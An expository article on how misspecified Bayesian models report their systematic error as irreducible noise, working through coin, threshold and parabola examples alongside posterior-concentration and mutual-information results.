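# How misspecified Bayesian models report their own error as irreducible noise

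## How a Bayesian model divides uncertainty into noise and ignorance

A Bayesian model is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to the possible values of its unknown quantities, called parameters, and revises those probabilities as data arrive. Its users can divide the uncertainty in a forecast into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is attributed to randomness in the outcome itself, such as the fall of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is attributed to lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair. This division depends on the model's assumptions and can be badly wrong when they are false.

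If a sequence of coin flips strictly alternates between heads and tails, every flip is predictable from the one before. But a model may assume that the flips are independent, with a fixed, unknown chance of heads. Since half the flips are heads, this model's probability concentrates around a chance of one half as the sequence grows. In the limit, the model attributes one bit of uncertainty per flip to noise, the most possible for a coin, and none to ignorance.

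When no setting of a model's parameters matches the process behind the data, the model still converges on the best-fitting setting as data accumulate, and its reported epistemic uncertainty goes to zero. The remaining error appears in the noise estimate or isn't reported at all. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, make much the same claim about machine learning in general: systematic error inflates the aleatoric estimate and is missing from the epistemic one.

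### From prior to forecast

A model class is a collection of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. For the coin, θ is the chance of heads and can be any number from 0 to 1. The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution over θ before any data; a uniform prior treats all values alike. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a given θ assigns to the observed data D. For independent flips with h heads and t tails it is θ^h (1 − θ)^t. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data:

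p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ)

The sign ∝ means that one rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

With a uniform prior and 5 heads in 10 flips, the posterior density at θ = 0.5 is about 2.4 times the density at θ = 0.7. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the ratio is more than 10^37. This gathering of probability around one value is called posterior concentration.

To forecast the next outcome y, the model averages the forecasts of all parameter values, weighted by the posterior. The average is the posterior predictive:

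p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here x stands for the forecast's inputs; the coin example has none. The exact integral can rarely be computed for large models, so practitioners draw parameter values from the posterior and average the resulting forecasts, as Simeone and Romano (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*. If these forecasts differ widely, epistemic uncertainty is high.

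Information theory supplies a measure of uncertainty and a measure of error. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with a 90% chance of heads has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a forecast q lies from the true distribution p:

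KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence of a forecast q from the truth p is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If a forecaster receives a penalty of −log₂ q(y) whenever y happens, the average penalty is the entropy of the truth plus the divergence of the forecast from it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) uses this standard identity. For example, if a coin has a 90% chance of heads and the forecaster says 50%, the average penalty is 1 bit per flip. Of this, 0.47 bits are unavoidable and 0.53 bits come from the wrong forecast.

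### The two decompositions

For numerical outcomes the usual measure of uncertainty is the variance, which splits as follows:

Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ])

The left side is the variance of the posterior predictive, which is the total uncertainty. On the right, E[y | x, θ] and Var(y | x, θ) are the mean and variance that the outcome would have if θ were the true value, and the outer E and Var are taken over the posterior. The expected variance is the average noise across plausible parameter values and serves as the aleatoric part. The variance of the means measures how much the predicted mean varies across those values and serves as the epistemic part. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two parameter values, one predicting a mean temperature of 10 degrees and the other 14, each with a variance of 4. The expected variance is 4, the variance of the means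 is also 4, and the total is 8.

For outcomes that fall into categories, entropy takes the place of variance:

H(y | x, D) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x, D)

The left side is the entropy of the posterior predictive. The aleatoric part, E[H(y | x, θ)], is the average entropy of the forecasts given by individual parameter values. The remainder, I(y; θ | x, D), is the mutual information, which measures how much observing the next outcome would reduce the model's uncertainty about its parameters, on average. It is zero when all parameter values in the posterior's support give the same forecast.

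Two models can make the same forecast but divide its uncertainty in opposite ways. Suppose one model's posterior puts all its probability on a fair coin, and another's puts equal probability on a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. Both models forecast heads with a probability of 50%, so each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. The whole bit is expected entropy (noise) in the first model and mutual information (ignorance) in the second, where a single flip removes it.

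The entropy version entered machine learning through the problem of choosing which data to collect, which the statistician Dennis Lindley had studied in 1956. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to find the input whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior. Computing this directly requires a new posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive. They instead computed the mutual information, which equals the expected reduction but requires only the current posterior and the entropies of forecasts. The mutual information is largest where individual parameter values give confident forecasts that contradict one another, so they named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

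Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, did much to popularize the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in deep learning. Their network outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel of an image. They ran it many times with randomly chosen weights switched off, to approximate draws from the posterior, and took the average of the variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of the means as epistemic uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived both decompositions for Bayesian neural networks. Researchers dispute what the two terms should mean. Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as the kind that "can be explained away given enough data", but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not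 the Reducible Kind*, proved that this definition can conflict with mutual information as a measure.

### A coin that the model can describe

Suppose the coin is fair and its flips are independent. Let y = 1 for heads and y = 0 for tails, so that, given θ, a flip has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ). With a uniform prior on θ, the variance of the means after n flips, half of them heads, is 1 / (4(n + 3)).

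| | 5 heads in 10 flips | 500 heads in 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected variance (aleatoric) | 0.231 | 0.24975 |
| Variance of the means (epistemic) | 0.019 | 0.00025 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 0.942 bits | 0.9993 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.058 bits | 0.0007 bits |

The forecast is 50% both times, so the total uncertainty does not change. The additional 990 flips move almost all of the epistemic part into the aleatoric part, which approaches the coin's true noise, a variance of 0.25 or an entropy of 1 bit. In this case the reported division is right in the long run. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves a general version. If the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values, mutual information goes to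 zero and all the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

Even here, the division is only an estimate when data are scarce. After 10 flips of a fair coin, the mutual information is 0.058 bits, but unlimited further flips would leave the forecast at 50% and its entropy at 1 bit, so the actual reduction would be zero. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* includes an experiment with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 flips of a fair coin, in which such errors shrink as the number of flips grows.

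### When no parameter value is true

A model class is misspecified when no parameter value gives the true distribution of the data. In *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, Kato, Tax and Loog (2022) consider every model of the real world misspecified, because models simplify. One of their examples is a regression that assumes Gaussian (bell-curve) noise when the true noise produces extreme values far more often, a mismatch that more data cannot fix. In another, drivers at a fork go left or right, but a model restricted to a single bell curve predicts the average of the two, straight between the lanes. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026) raises the possibility that wind power forecasts assume constant noise when the noise varies from case to case.

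The alternating coin is misspecified in the same sense. No single chance of heads makes heads certain after tails and tails certain after heads. The model's likelihood, θ^h (1 − θ)^t, contains only the numbers of heads and tails, so their order drops out. A thousand alternating flips therefore produce exactly the posterior that a fair coin with 500 heads produces, and every figure in the table's right-hand column applies unchanged. (Most proofs that the posterior of a wrong model settles down assume independent data, an assumption that Shalizi (2009) dropped in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating*; for this coin the arithmetic is enough.)

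The model reports 0.9993 bits of noise and 0.0007 bits of ignorance, although the true noise is zero. Its 50% forecast has a log loss of 1 bit per flip. Since the entropy of the true next flip is zero, all of that loss is error, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Neither decomposition reveals this error, because both use only the model's own distributions. Simeone and Romano state that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified.

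Checking a forecaster's calibration can also fail to reveal this problem. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about half the days with a 50% forecast of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) consider weather that alternates between rain and no rain. A forecaster who always answers 50% is calibrated in the long run, as is one who gets every day right. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, distinguishes them by giving the constant forecast 0.25 and the perfect one 0. Checking calibration on every second day alone also distinguishes them, as *On Individual Risk* (2014) points out, because it rains on either all of those days or none. But this second test works only if someone already suspects the pattern, and the best possible forecaster of a fair coin would also get a Brier score of 0.25.

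### What people use the division for

The oldest use of this division is deciding where to gather data. Labels are often expensive, and buying more of them for an input with a noisy outcome won't make that outcome certain. Depeweg and colleagues trained a network on 750 points, most of them clustered in three places, with noise that varied from place to place. Epistemic uncertainty was highest where data were scarce, but those regions could not be identified from total uncertainty. In a harder task, predicting the movements of a simulated system, they used the network to select new data over 150 rounds. Selecting by mutual information gave a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of 1.18, compared with 0.57 for selecting by total entropy.

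Splitting uncertainty does not always help so much. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and counted the labels it needed to reach a 5% error rate. It needed 835 labels when they picked images at random, 355 when they picked by total entropy, and 335 when they picked by mutual information. Using total uncertainty therefore saved 480 labels, and splitting it saved only 20 more.

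People also use uncertainty to decide when a system should abstain and pass a case to a human. Kendall and Gal cite a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that a high reported uncertainty could have led to a better decision. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) tests measures of both kinds of uncertainty on classifiers that may decline to answer.

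Finally, the division affects decisions about when to stop improving a model. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives the usual reading that collecting more data is pointless when most of the uncertainty is aleatoric, while a large epistemic part means that better data or a better model could improve the forecasts. For the alternating coin, the advice about data is correct, since more flips would not improve this model's forecasts. But a developer would be wrong to conclude that no better model exists. A better model defines θ as the chance that a flip differs from the one before, again with a uniform prior. In the same 1,000 flips, all 999 comparisons show a change, so the new model predicts the next flip with 99.9% probability, and the total uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.011.

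## Where the posterior of a wrong model settles

For the alternating coin, counting heads was enough to show where the posterior settles. Other misspecified models need a general argument. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameter. The parameter values that still have appreciable probability then give nearly the same forecast, so the mutual information goes to zero.

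### Bayes' rule as a minimization

The best-fitting parameter, or pseudo-true parameter, θ*, is the value whose distribution has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. It also has the lowest expected log loss, because the loss and the divergence differ only by the entropy of the true distribution.

Bayes' rule leads to θ* because the posterior solves a minimization problem. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, use this known result for n independent observations. Among all distributions Q over the parameters, the posterior is the one that minimizes

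E_Q[Lₙ(θ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n

Here Lₙ(θ) is the average log loss of θ on the data, and E_Q is the average over Q. The first term favors parameter values that fit the data, and the second penalizes departures from the prior. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

A coin example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose that half of n flips are heads, that the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, and that Q must be uniform on an interval of width w around one half. The divergence of Q from the prior is then ln(1/w), which grows as the interval narrows. Widening the interval brings in values that fit worse, and the average loss rises by about w²/6. The sum w²/6 + ln(1/w)/n is smallest at w = √(3/n), which is 0.17 after 100 flips and 0.017 after 10,000. This Q has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), almost exactly that of the true posterior.

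With unlimited data, the penalty disappears and Lₙ(θ) approaches the expected loss of θ. The objective is then an average of expected losses weighted by Q, which cannot be lower than the smallest expected loss. If θ* is unique, Q must therefore put all its probability on θ* to reach the minimum, whether or not θ* is true. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) attributes this collapse to the first term being linear in Q.

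The formula averages the losses of individual parameter values, which is different from the loss of their averaged forecast. A mixture of several values may forecast better than θ* does, and the posterior will still collapse onto θ*. (McLatchie and colleagues also construct a posterior that minimizes the loss of the averaged forecast and so need not concentrate.)

### Theorems and their conditions

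*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior of an incorrect model ends up inside a set called the asymptotic carrier. This set, which may contain more than one point, depends on the model, the parameter values the prior allows, and the actual distribution of the data. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point. Exponential families, which include the coin model and the Gaussian with unknown mean, behave well under mild assumptions.

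The economist Halbert White proved a matching result in 1982 for the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that gives the observed data the highest probability. The estimate converges to θ*, whether or not the model is correct, if the data are independent, the range of parameters is closed and bounded, θ* is unique, and some technical conditions hold.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the shape of the posterior on its way to this limit. For large n it is approximately a normal distribution centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance matrix

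Σ ≈ (nV)⁻¹

The matrix V contains the second derivatives, at θ*, of the divergence between the truth and the model. It measures how steeply the fit worsens as θ moves away from θ*. The main conditions for independent data are:

- θ* is unique and does not lie on the edge of the parameter space.
- The log likelihood varies smoothly near θ*, and V is positive definite, so the fit worsens in every direction.
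- The prior density is continuous and positive near θ*.
- Statistical tests can distinguish θ* from parameter values far away from it.

These conditions are similar to those of the classical Bernstein-von Mises theorem, which covers correct models. In both cases, the posterior standard deviation of each parameter falls in proportion to 1/√n.

Once the posterior has concentrated, averaging over it barely changes the forecast. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved, without assuming the model is correct, that the posterior predictive approaches the forecast of the maximum-likelihood estimate. They take this as formal support for the statistical folklore that uncertainty about parameters matters less for predictive accuracy than uncertainty about the data and the model.

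### How fast the mutual information falls

Kirsch and Gal's *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling* (2022) provides what is needed to calculate the mutual information at an input x when the posterior is normal. This mutual information is the expected drop in the posterior's entropy.

The entropy of a normal posterior with covariance Σ is ½ ln det Σ plus a constant. A new observation adds to the inverse of the covariance. On average, it adds roughly F(x), the model's Fisher information at x, which measures how sharply an outcome at x would distinguish θ* from nearby parameter values if the model were true. The inverse covariance therefore goes from Σ⁻¹ to Σ⁻¹ + F(x), and the entropy falls by ½ ln det(I + F(x)Σ), where I is the identity matrix. When Σ is small, this is about half the trace of F(x)Σ (the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). Substituting (nV)⁻¹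 for Σ gives

I(y; θ | x, D) ≈ ½ tr[F(x)Σ] ≈ tr[F(x)V⁻¹] / (2n)

The mutual information therefore falls as 1/n. If the average of F(x) over the inputs equals V, the average trace is d, the number of parameters, and the average mutual information is d/(2n) nats. The two matrices are equal when the model is correct, and also for some common misspecified models, including logistic regression and a straight line with Gaussian noise. In other misspecified models they can differ, because F(x) is the curvature of the log loss expected under the model and V is the curvature expected under the truth. A difference between them changes the constant but not the 1/n rate.

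The coin has one parameter, so after 1,000 flips the formula gives 1/2,000 of a nat, or 0.0007 bits. That value matches the exact figure for both the fair coin and the alternating one. After 10 flips the formula gives 0.072 bits, whereas the exact figure is 0.058, because the prior still matters.

A straight line shows what happens at individual inputs. Suppose that the model fixes the noise variance at σ², and that the training inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation s. Then

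I(y; θ | x, D) ≈ (1 + x²/s²) / (2n)

The average over inputs is 2/(2n), or 1/(2n) each for the slope and the intercept. With 1,000 data points, that is 0.001 nats. Ten standard deviations from the center, it is about 0.05 nats, which falls to 0.0005 with 100,000 data points. The model's epistemic uncertainty is therefore almost zero even far from the data, where there are no observations to test whether the line continues. In the other decomposition, the epistemic part is the variance of the means, σ²(1 + x²/s²)/n, which also falls as 1/n.

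For the line, with a fixed noise variance and a normal prior, the posterior covariance depends only on the inputs, so a statistician could calculate the mutual information before seeing any outcomes. It is the same whether the data lie close to a line or follow a different curve. In the general formula, F(x) and V describe how the model's fit changes around θ*. The formula omits the divergence between the truth and the model at θ*, which Jiménez and colleagues call approximation error.

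Mutual information vanishes as the parameter values with posterior weight come to give the same forecast, even if that forecast is wrong. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* proves that it vanishes for well-specified models, and presents the proof as confirmation that mutual information "captures exactly the uncertainty data can resolve". Correct specification matters for the theorem's other conclusion, that the remaining uncertainty equals the true noise.

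### Credible sets of the wrong width

Misspecification also causes a problem with the posterior's width. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. In a correct model with plenty of data, the set also contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated data sets. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in 2012 that, in general, this rate does not hold for θ* when the model is wrong.

The maximum-likelihood estimate varies from one data set to the next, with a covariance of approximately

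V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

where J is the covariance, under the truth, of the derivative of the log likelihood at θ*. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because J stands between two copies of V⁻¹. In a correct model J equals V, so the expression reduces to the posterior covariance, V⁻¹/n. In a wrong model the two can differ, and the credible set is then centered correctly but has the wrong width.

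Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a Gaussian model with unknown mean and a variance fixed at 1. If the data have variance σ², the 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on each side of the estimate, when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. The interval contains the best-fitting mean in only 49% of data sets when σ = 3, whatever their size, and in more than 99.9% when σ = 1/2. The alternating coin, which falls outside the theorem because its flips are not independent, is an extreme case of an interval that is too wide. After 1,000 flips the posterior standard deviation is 0.016, but every such sequence has exactly 500 heads, so the estimate does not vary.

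Correcting the posterior's width would not make it reflect the model error. In the Gaussian example, replacing the posterior covariance with the sandwich covariance changes the mutual information from 1/(2n) to σ²/(2n), which still goes to zero as n grows. The sandwich covariance correctly measures uncertainty about where θ* is, but it does not measure how far θ* is from the truth.

### A coin with two equally wrong values

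The argument so far assumes a single best-fitting parameter. Suppose instead that a fair coin has a model with only two possible chances of heads, 1/4 and 3/4, each with a prior probability of one half. Both values have the same divergence from the truth, 0.21 bits. After h heads and t tails, the posterior odds of 3/4 against 1/4 are

3^(h − t)

A lead of two heads gives odds of 9 to 1, and a lead of ten gives 59,049 to 1. The lead typically grows as √n, even though the proportion of heads approaches one half. After 100 flips, the posterior has a 62% chance of giving one of the two values more than 99% probability. The chance is 87% after 1,000 flips and 99.6% after a million. By symmetry, the two values are equally likely to be favored.

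The posterior never settles, however. The lead is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often, and each time it does, the posterior returns to even odds. The lead changes sides about 12 times on average in the first 1,000 flips and about 400 times in the first million. This is consistent with Berk's 1966 paper, which allows for a posterior that doesn't converge to any distribution over the carrier. Huggins and Miller (2020) proved a general version for two equally wrong models in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*. In large samples, one model has a posterior probability near 1, and each model is equally likely to be that one.

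In this example the mutual information still tends to zero, but more slowly than before. It is 0.19 bits when heads and tails are tied, 0.07 bits when one side leads by two, and negligible when one side leads by ten. Ties and near-ties become rarer in proportion to 1/√n, so the average mutual information falls at the same rate, to about 0.009 bits after 1,000 flips and 0.0003 after a million. The forecast is exactly right only at a tie, when the two wrong values average to one half. It is therefore most accurate when the model's uncertainty about which value is correct is greatest, and more data usually make it worse.

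Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect in Bayesian updating. Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, argues that two equally wrong hypotheses should end up equally probable, since the evidence gives no reason to prefer either. Autzen adds that the problem persists if each hypothesis is a range of values. If both ranges stop short of one half, one hypothesis again becomes almost certain. If they extend up to one half, the posterior probability of each hypothesis in a large sample is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, works through the same puzzle with the values 0.45 and 0.55. The problem arises because Bayes' rule multiplies the difference in average loss by n. But Giordano notes that without a factor like this, the posterior could not pick out the better of two models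 when the difference between them is arbitrarily small.

Exact ties are unlikely, but near-ties can have a similar effect until the sample is large enough. If the coin's true chance of heads is 51%, 3/4 is the better value and the posterior eventually concentrates on it. After 1,000 flips, though, the lead of heads over tails averages 20 with a standard deviation of 32, and in about one run in five the posterior gives the worse value more than 99% probability. By 100,000 flips this practically never happens. Huggins and Miller point to the same instability in the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, where several wrong trees may fit the data almost equally well.

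### Infinite-dimensional classes and neural networks

Some model classes are too large for a finite list of parameters, such as the class of all smooth curves. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior can still concentrate around the distribution closest to the truth. They measured this by a radius εₙ that shrinks as data accumulate, and required two conditions:

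- The prior must give enough probability to distributions that fit nearly as well as the closest one: at least e^(−Lnεₙ²) for some constant L.
- The class must not be too complex. A limited number of sets, at most e^(nεₙ²), must cover the distributions at any given distance beyond εₙ, and data must be able to rule out each set.

A more complex class needs a larger radius, so the theorem guarantees slower concentration. The formula d/(2n) no longer applies, because there is no finite d. The posterior may still settle on a distribution that is right in the respect that matters. In one example, a regression model wrongly assumes Gaussian noise, but its curve still converges to the true one.

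When such conditions fail, the posterior can concentrate away from the truth even if the prior supports it. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) describes an example by Andrew Barron in which the data are uniform between 0 and 1. The prior gives positive probability to every Kullback-Leibler neighborhood of the uniform distribution, but also includes a family of rapidly oscillating densities. The posterior concentrates on densities that give intervals nearly the right probabilities but differ greatly from the uniform density at individual points. This is the only known counterexample of its kind. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) reports a more ordinary failure, in which a regression's posterior moves to ever larger and worse models as data accumulate.

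Neural networks violate the assumption of a unique θ* for a simpler reason. If two hidden units in the same layer swap all their weights, the network still computes the same function. A layer of ten units therefore has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements, and the posterior does not favor any of them. This alone does not affect the argument, because mutual information depends on forecasts, and equivalent arrangements give identical forecasts.

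A greater difficulty is that different weights may give the same predictions wherever there are data and different predictions elsewhere. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them, so the mutual information can stay large at inputs unlike the training data, whereas the straight line's does not. The 1/n formula is also unreliable for networks. Kirsch and Gal warn that the normal approximation can fail when there are too few data or when the posterior of an over-parameterized model has several peaks. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, the formula gives d/(2n) = 10 nats, but the mutual information for a label with ten categories cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. McLatchie and colleagues also state that Bayesian neural networks never meet the assumptions of their proof about single-parameter forecasts.

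## How the model's error comes to be reported as noise

A wrong model's reported epistemic uncertainty goes to zero because its posterior concentrates. What happens to the model error, the gap between the true distribution and the best-fitting parameter's forecast, depends on whether the model class can adjust the confidence of its forecasts. If it can, the whole error ends up in the reported noise, so the total uncertainty is right on average but its division into noise and epistemic uncertainty is wrong (mislabelled error). If it can't, the error may appear in neither part, in which case the total is wrong too (missing error).

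### The argument step by step

1. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameter, θ*.
2. Reported epistemic uncertainty measures only disagreement among the parameter values that the posterior still allows, so it goes to zero.
3. The model counts the rest of its uncertainty as noise. In the limit, the reported noise is the entropy of θ*'s forecast.
4. The model class can rescale its own confidence. Besides the forecast of θ*, it contains slightly bolder and slightly more cautious versions of that forecast.
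5. If a class can rescale its confidence, the average entropy of its best-fitting forecast equals that forecast's average log loss.
6. The average log loss equals the true noise plus the model error, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

It follows that the reported noise equals the true noise plus the model error.

Premise 1 rests on the concentration theorems and has the same exceptions. Premises 2 and 3 describe an accounting convention. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) connects this convention to the usual machine learning setting, where the training data are fixed. Only the parameters can then vary, so researchers attribute epistemic uncertainty to them alone and call the remaining expected entropy aleatoric. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points out that a posterior with all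 its weight on one parameter value cannot express epistemic uncertainty, whether or not the model has any. A reported epistemic uncertainty of zero therefore need not mean that nothing is left to learn.

Premise 6 is the identity from the introduction. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) applies that identity at each input separately and calls the divergence the excess risk, because even a perfect forecaster's average loss would equal the true entropy.

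That leaves premise 4, which is true of some model classes and false of others, and premise 5, which needs a proof.

### Why average entropy equals average loss

Let p(y | x) be the forecast of θ* at input x. To rescale its confidence, raise every probability to a power β and divide by the sum:

p_β(y | x) = p(y | x)^β / Z_β(x), where Z_β(x) = Σ p(y | x)^β

With β = 1 this is the original forecast. A larger β makes the forecast more confident, and a smaller one makes it less confident. For example, a 90% chance of rain becomes 98.8% with β = 2 and 75% with β = 1/2.

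The expected log loss of the rescaled forecast is

L(β) = −β E[ln p(y | x)] + E[ln Z_β(x)]

where E averages over the true distribution of inputs and outcomes. At β = 1, the derivative of ln Z_β(x) is Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x), which is minus the entropy of the forecast. Therefore

L′(1) = −E[ln p(y | x)] − E[H(p(· | x))]

The derivative of L(β) at β = 1 is the average log loss minus the average entropy. Suppose the class contains p_β for all β close to 1, both above and below. None of these forecasts can have a lower expected loss than p, because θ* has the lowest loss in the class. L(β) therefore has a minimum at β = 1, so its derivative there is zero and the average entropy equals the average log loss.

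Combining this with premise 6 gives

average reported noise = average true noise + average KL(truth ‖ forecast)

The proof does not assume that the class contains the truth. If it does, the divergence is zero and the reported noise is correct.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the identity for probability distributions over whole texts. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) derives it for classifiers on a finite set of labelled examples. It also proves that the loss is convex in β, so the sign of the difference between a forecast's average loss and its average entropy shows whether the forecast is overconfident or underconfident. If the loss is larger, the forecast is overconfident, and a smaller β would improve it.

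Many common models can rescale their confidence. Multiplying all the weights of a logistic regression by β multiplies its log odds by β. A neural network classifier can be rescaled in the same way if the weights in its last layer are unrestricted. Raising a Gaussian density to the power β divides its variance by β, so a Gaussian model needs only a free variance. The coin model can too, because θ can take any value between 0 and 1.

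In a coin model that allows only the chances 1/4 and 3/4, the model's error cannot show up as reported noise. When the true coin is fair, either value gives an average log loss of 1.21 bits, of which 1 bit is true noise and 0.21 bits is model error. The reported noise is the entropy of either value, 0.81 bits, which includes none of the model error and is less than the true noise.

### The threshold example

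In the threshold example, all of the reported noise is error. The input X is uniform between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 exactly when X is more than 1/2 away from zero. Anyone who knows the rule can predict every label, so the true noise is zero. The model is logistic regression, which gives label 1 the probability

p(1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx)))

As x increases, this curve can rise, fall or stay flat, but it cannot fall and then rise as the labels do. Because the labels are symmetric around zero, the slopes b and −b have the same expected loss. The loss is convex, so the slope halfway between them, zero, is at least as good as either. Half the labels are 1, so the best flat forecast is a probability of 1/2.

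The model therefore reports one bit of noise at every input. Its log loss is also one bit, all of which is model error. With two parameters, the mutual information averages 1/n nats, which is 0.0014 bits after 1,000 observations. At x = 1, where the label is always 1, the model estimates the probability of that label at near 50%, with a 95% credible interval that extends only about six percentage points on either side.

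This interval has the right width for the best-fitting probability. The forecast of 1/2 misses every label by exactly 1/2, so the sandwich covariance equals the posterior covariance. The credible intervals therefore contain the best-fitting values about as often as they should, but they do not reflect the model's error.

Adding x² as an input would help this model, though more data would not. With x², logistic regression can approximate the true rule as closely as desired, and the best attainable log loss falls to zero.

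### The parabola example

The parabola example is less extreme because it has some true noise. X is again uniform between −1 and 1, and Y equals X² plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.01. The model is a straight line with Gaussian noise of unknown variance.

By symmetry the best line is flat, and its height is the average of X², which is 1/3. Grünwald and van Ommen show that the best-fitting variance of a linear model equals the average squared error of its predictions, whether or not the line has the right shape. Here that gives

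0.0989 = 0.01 + 0.0889

The 0.01 is true noise, and the 0.0889 is the average squared distance between the parabola and the line. The model reports their sum, 0.0989, as the noise variance, which is almost ten times the true value. The entropy of the reported noise exceeds that of the true noise by ½ ln(0.0989 / 0.01), or 1.15 nats, which equals the average divergence of the forecast from the truth.

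Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) explain in *Models as Approximations, Part I* why a systematic error can look like noise. They divide the difference between an outcome and the best line into a nonlinearity, which depends only on the input, and noise. When inputs are random, the nonlinearity varies from one observation to the next, just as noise does. It also causes sampling error. Even if the parabola had no noise, the slopes of lines fitted to different samples of 1,000 points would have a standard deviation of about 0.02.

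The reported epistemic uncertainty is tiny by comparison. After 1,000 observations, the standard error of the predicted mean at x = 1 is about 0.02. The actual error there is 0.67, because the line predicts 1/3 and the true mean is 1. After 100,000 observations, the standard error falls to about 0.002, but the actual error is still 0.67.

The model's 95% prediction interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.95 at every input, which is about three times as wide as the interval of a model given the true parabola. Overall, it contains about 96% of outcomes. It contains more than 99.7% of them when x is within 0.8 of zero, but only about 31% at x = ±1.

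### Three ways to treat the noise

The parabola's error depends only on the line, but the uncertainty the model reports depends on how the analyst treats the variance. The analyst can fix it in advance, estimate one value for all inputs, or let it vary with the input. The table compares the results for large samples, with the line held at 1/3. The true noise variance is 0.01 in every row.

| Input | Fixed variance | One free variance | Input-dependent variance | Actual average squared error |
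|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| x = ±0.58 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| x = ±1 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.454 | 0.454 |
| Average over inputs | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

If the analyst fixes the noise variance in advance, the reported noise is just the value they chose. Suppose they know the measuring instrument well and set the variance to the correct value, 0.01. The reported noise is then right, but the prediction interval leaves out the model's own error, so the 95% interval contains only about 38% of outcomes. If they had set the variance to 1, the reported uncertainty would be far too large, and more data would not change that either.

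Analysts often fix the variance unintentionally. Zhang, Ma and colleagues note in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023) that training a network to minimize squared error is equivalent to assuming Gaussian noise with constant variance. Most implementations leave that variance out of the calculation, so the network does not estimate the noise.

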